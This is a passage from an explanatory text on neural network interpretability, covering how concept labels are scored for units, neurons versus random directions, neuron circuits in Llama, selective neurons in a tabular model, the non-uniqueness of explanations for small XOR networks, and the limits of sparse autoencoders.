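If we look only at pictures that activate the unit, we can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and if we look only at pictures that fit the description, we can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". The last column, intersection over union (IoU), separates all three.

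Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 methods for scoring how well a description fits a unit. They made the labels for a correct description too narrow or too broad, which should lower a reliable score. Only five methods passed both tests, including intersection over union (IoU) and the ordinary correlation coefficient. The method that is probably the most common failed. It checks whether the inputs that activate a unit most strongly fit the description.

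### Comparing units with random directions

A unit may match a concept simply because most directions in the hidden layer do. To find out whether units are special, we have to compare them with other directions.

Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random combinations of units in image classifiers. Vitalab's *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2021), a summary of their paper, describes the test. The researchers chose a random vector v and looked for the images x that gave the largest values of φ(x)·v, where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for x. Many of these images had related content, as did the top images for single units. The researchers found no distinction between single high-level units and random combinations of them, and suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

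The pentagon shows why random directions can pass such a test. Take a direction 20° from feature 1 and 52° from feature 2. If only one feature is active at a time, feature 1 can produce a value along this direction of up to 94% of its vector's length, and feature 2 up to 62%. Every input with a value above 62% therefore contains feature 1, even though the direction doesn't line up with any feature.

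A test with a stricter score gave the opposite result. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether most directions in a layer are interpretable or whether training aligns concepts with individual units. Rotating the layer should make no difference in the first case, but should reduce the number of directions that match concepts in the second. The researchers applied random rotations to a layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and measured how well each direction matched labeled concepts by intersection over union (IoU). Rotation reduced interpretability significantly. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched better than the best direction in the rotated layer.

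Godfrey and colleagues later found the same pattern in ResNet-50. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable units in state-of-the-art vision models, including ones trained without labels. The comparison with random rotations is good evidence that the units' axes are special in these networks, but it doesn't show that every unit has a meaning. It also doesn't rule out other directions that match a concept better than the units do, because a random rotation is unlikely to include the best directions in a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

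A unit that matches a concept may also matter little to the network's performance. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to its importance for the task. They describe a similar finding in the brain's prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode information about a task from the activity of many neurons after excluding those individually selective for it.

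### Small circuits in language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to clean features. Many researchers therefore stopped using neurons to trace how these models work and turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features from a layer's activity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons were a worse choice.

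They studied Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers contain blocks of hidden neurons called MLPs. The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four versions of the task. They then tested the highest-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs in two ways:

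- Keep these neurons as they are and set all the others to their average values. A good circuit preserves the preference.
- Set these neurons to their average values and keep the others. The preference should disappear.

About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, and features from sparse autoencoders needed circuits of about the same size. Earlier studies had made neurons look worse by using the coordinates of the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' values. With the same ranking method, circuits in those coordinates were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues think this is because an activation function acts on each neuron separately, but not on each output coordinate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, since the output also has fewer dimensions than the hidden layer.

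They also asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

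This shows that a single neuron can have a strong and understandable effect. But a small circuit can also contain neurons with more than one meaning. One neuron in the agreement circuit is strongly positive for the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Which of these is positive is arbitrary, because a neuron in this model applies SiLU to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by a second. Negating the second sum's weights flips the sign of the neuron's output, and negating its outgoing weights as well leaves the network's function unchanged.

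### Medical codes in a tabular model

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, that respond to a single concept. Knauer and Rodner gave the model records from emergency departments and used patients' diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each code, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by how much their values revealed about whether a patient had that code. A neuron's selectivity for a code, which is at most 1, is high if the neuron ranks near the top for that code and much lower for the others.

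Most neurons were neither informative nor selective. Knauer and Rodner picked out the neuron with the best balance of the two for each of four prediction tasks, and the result was statistically significant for two:

| Prediction | Best-matching code | Selectivity | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital abnormalities | 0.73 | Yes |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 0.62 | Yes |
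| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | No |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 0.30 | No |

No neuron had a selectivity above 0.73, so Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had not found any "grandmother cells". By their formula, the neuron in the first row ranked only fifth for congenital abnormalities, so four other neurons were at least as informative about that code. They compared their search with methods that select small sets of neurons, not with rotated directions. The results therefore suggest that some neurons are moderately selective, but not that the neurons' axes are special compared with other directions.

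### Many explanations for one network

Even if we know every weight in a network, there may be several ways to explain what its units do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They tried two common approaches to explaining one network that had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

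The first approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still computes XOR when the rest is removed, and then interpret each of its units as a logic gate such as AND or OR. Each interpretation has to fit the unit's values and agree with the gates that feed into it. The second approach is to start with a formula for XOR and look for units that could hold its intermediate results. Matches were tested by replacing the units' values with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted.

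| Type of explanation | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Ways to locate two candidate formulas in the network | 159 |

The circuits averaged about 536 interpretations each, and both candidate formulas passed. A fuller search would have found more formulas, since Méloux and colleagues listed 56 for XOR in similar networks.

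To see how this can happen when the weights are known, consider a shallow network that computes XOR on binary inputs:

3ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 4ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ½).

| Number of inputs equal to 1 | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If we count unit A as "on" above 0.5 and unit B as "on" above 1, A computes OR and B computes AND. If we instead set the thresholds at 1.5 for A and 0.25 for B, A computes AND and B computes OR. In both cases the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. The function on all real inputs determines these two units up to order and scale, but the weights don't determine where to divide a unit's values into "on" and "off".

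An intervention can settle whether unit A represents OR or AND. Suppose both inputs are 0 and we set A to 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 6, which we can read as "on". We would expect this if A represents OR, because OR is then on while AND is off. If A represents AND, the output should have stayed off.

Interventions can't always determine which unit carries a feature. In a network with two hidden layers, a unit in the first layer might compute OR and send it only to a unit in the second layer that copies it. Changing either unit would have the same effect on the output, so OR could be assigned to either one. Méloux and colleagues count these two assignments as incompatible explanations, even though the algorithm is the same. Their totals therefore overstate how many different algorithms fit the network, although they did find more than one.

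As the width of both hidden layers grew from 2 to 5 units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the formula approach. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to a formula, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Spare units seem to be part of the reason there were so many explanations, because training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

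The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with each of these.

Méloux and colleagues write that several explanations may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control a network. Those who want a unique explanation will need stricter criteria, since preferring the simplest one still left more than one candidate in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently from their small networks, but say that anyone who expects explanations to become unique at larger scales has to show why.

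The same caution applies to the circuits in Llama. Finding 200 neurons that nearly reproduce a behavior doesn't rule out other sets that would do as well. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that removing a circuit can show that it affects the model's behavior, but not that it is the only place the computation could be.

### Do learned dictionaries do better?

If features lie along mixtures of units, we could try to find those mixtures directly. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The learned set is often called a dictionary.

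A standard sparse autoencoder is a shallow ReLU network, so for generic weights its function determines its features up to order and scale. But another autoencoder trained on the same activity might still find different features.

Sparsity alone can favor different features from those we had in mind. Suppose a layer represents "red" as (1, 0), "triangle" as (0, 1) and a red triangle as their sum, (1, 1). A dictionary with two features, red and triangle, can reconstruct all three, but needs both features for the red triangle. Adding a third feature for red triangles makes the dictionary sparser, because each input then needs only one feature. The "red" feature is then off for red triangles. Both dictionaries fit the activity exactly, so we can't determine from the activity alone which one contains the real features.

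Arora and colleagues mention related faults in trained autoencoders. One feature may split into several narrower ones, or a narrow feature may take over some of the cases a broader one should cover. Their reconstructions are also imperfect, leaving an error that no feature explains. Neurons avoid this error because they are part of the original model. Arora and colleagues recommend trying neurons first for these reasons and because neurons gave equally small circuits.

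Hu and colleagues, citing Leask and colleagues (2025), write that autoencoders' features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that individual features can differ between training runs while the subspaces they occupy remain reproducible. For example, two runs may represent certain information in the same plane but use different directions within it. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis.

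Features that are easy to describe aren't necessarily unique either. Joshi and colleagues note that automated scores for feature descriptions can be high even for random structure. They see more promise in training methods that use additional information. One such method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of examples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if they vary in sufficiently diverse ways across the pairs. This guarantee depends on how the examples differ, which can't be determined from a network's weights alone.
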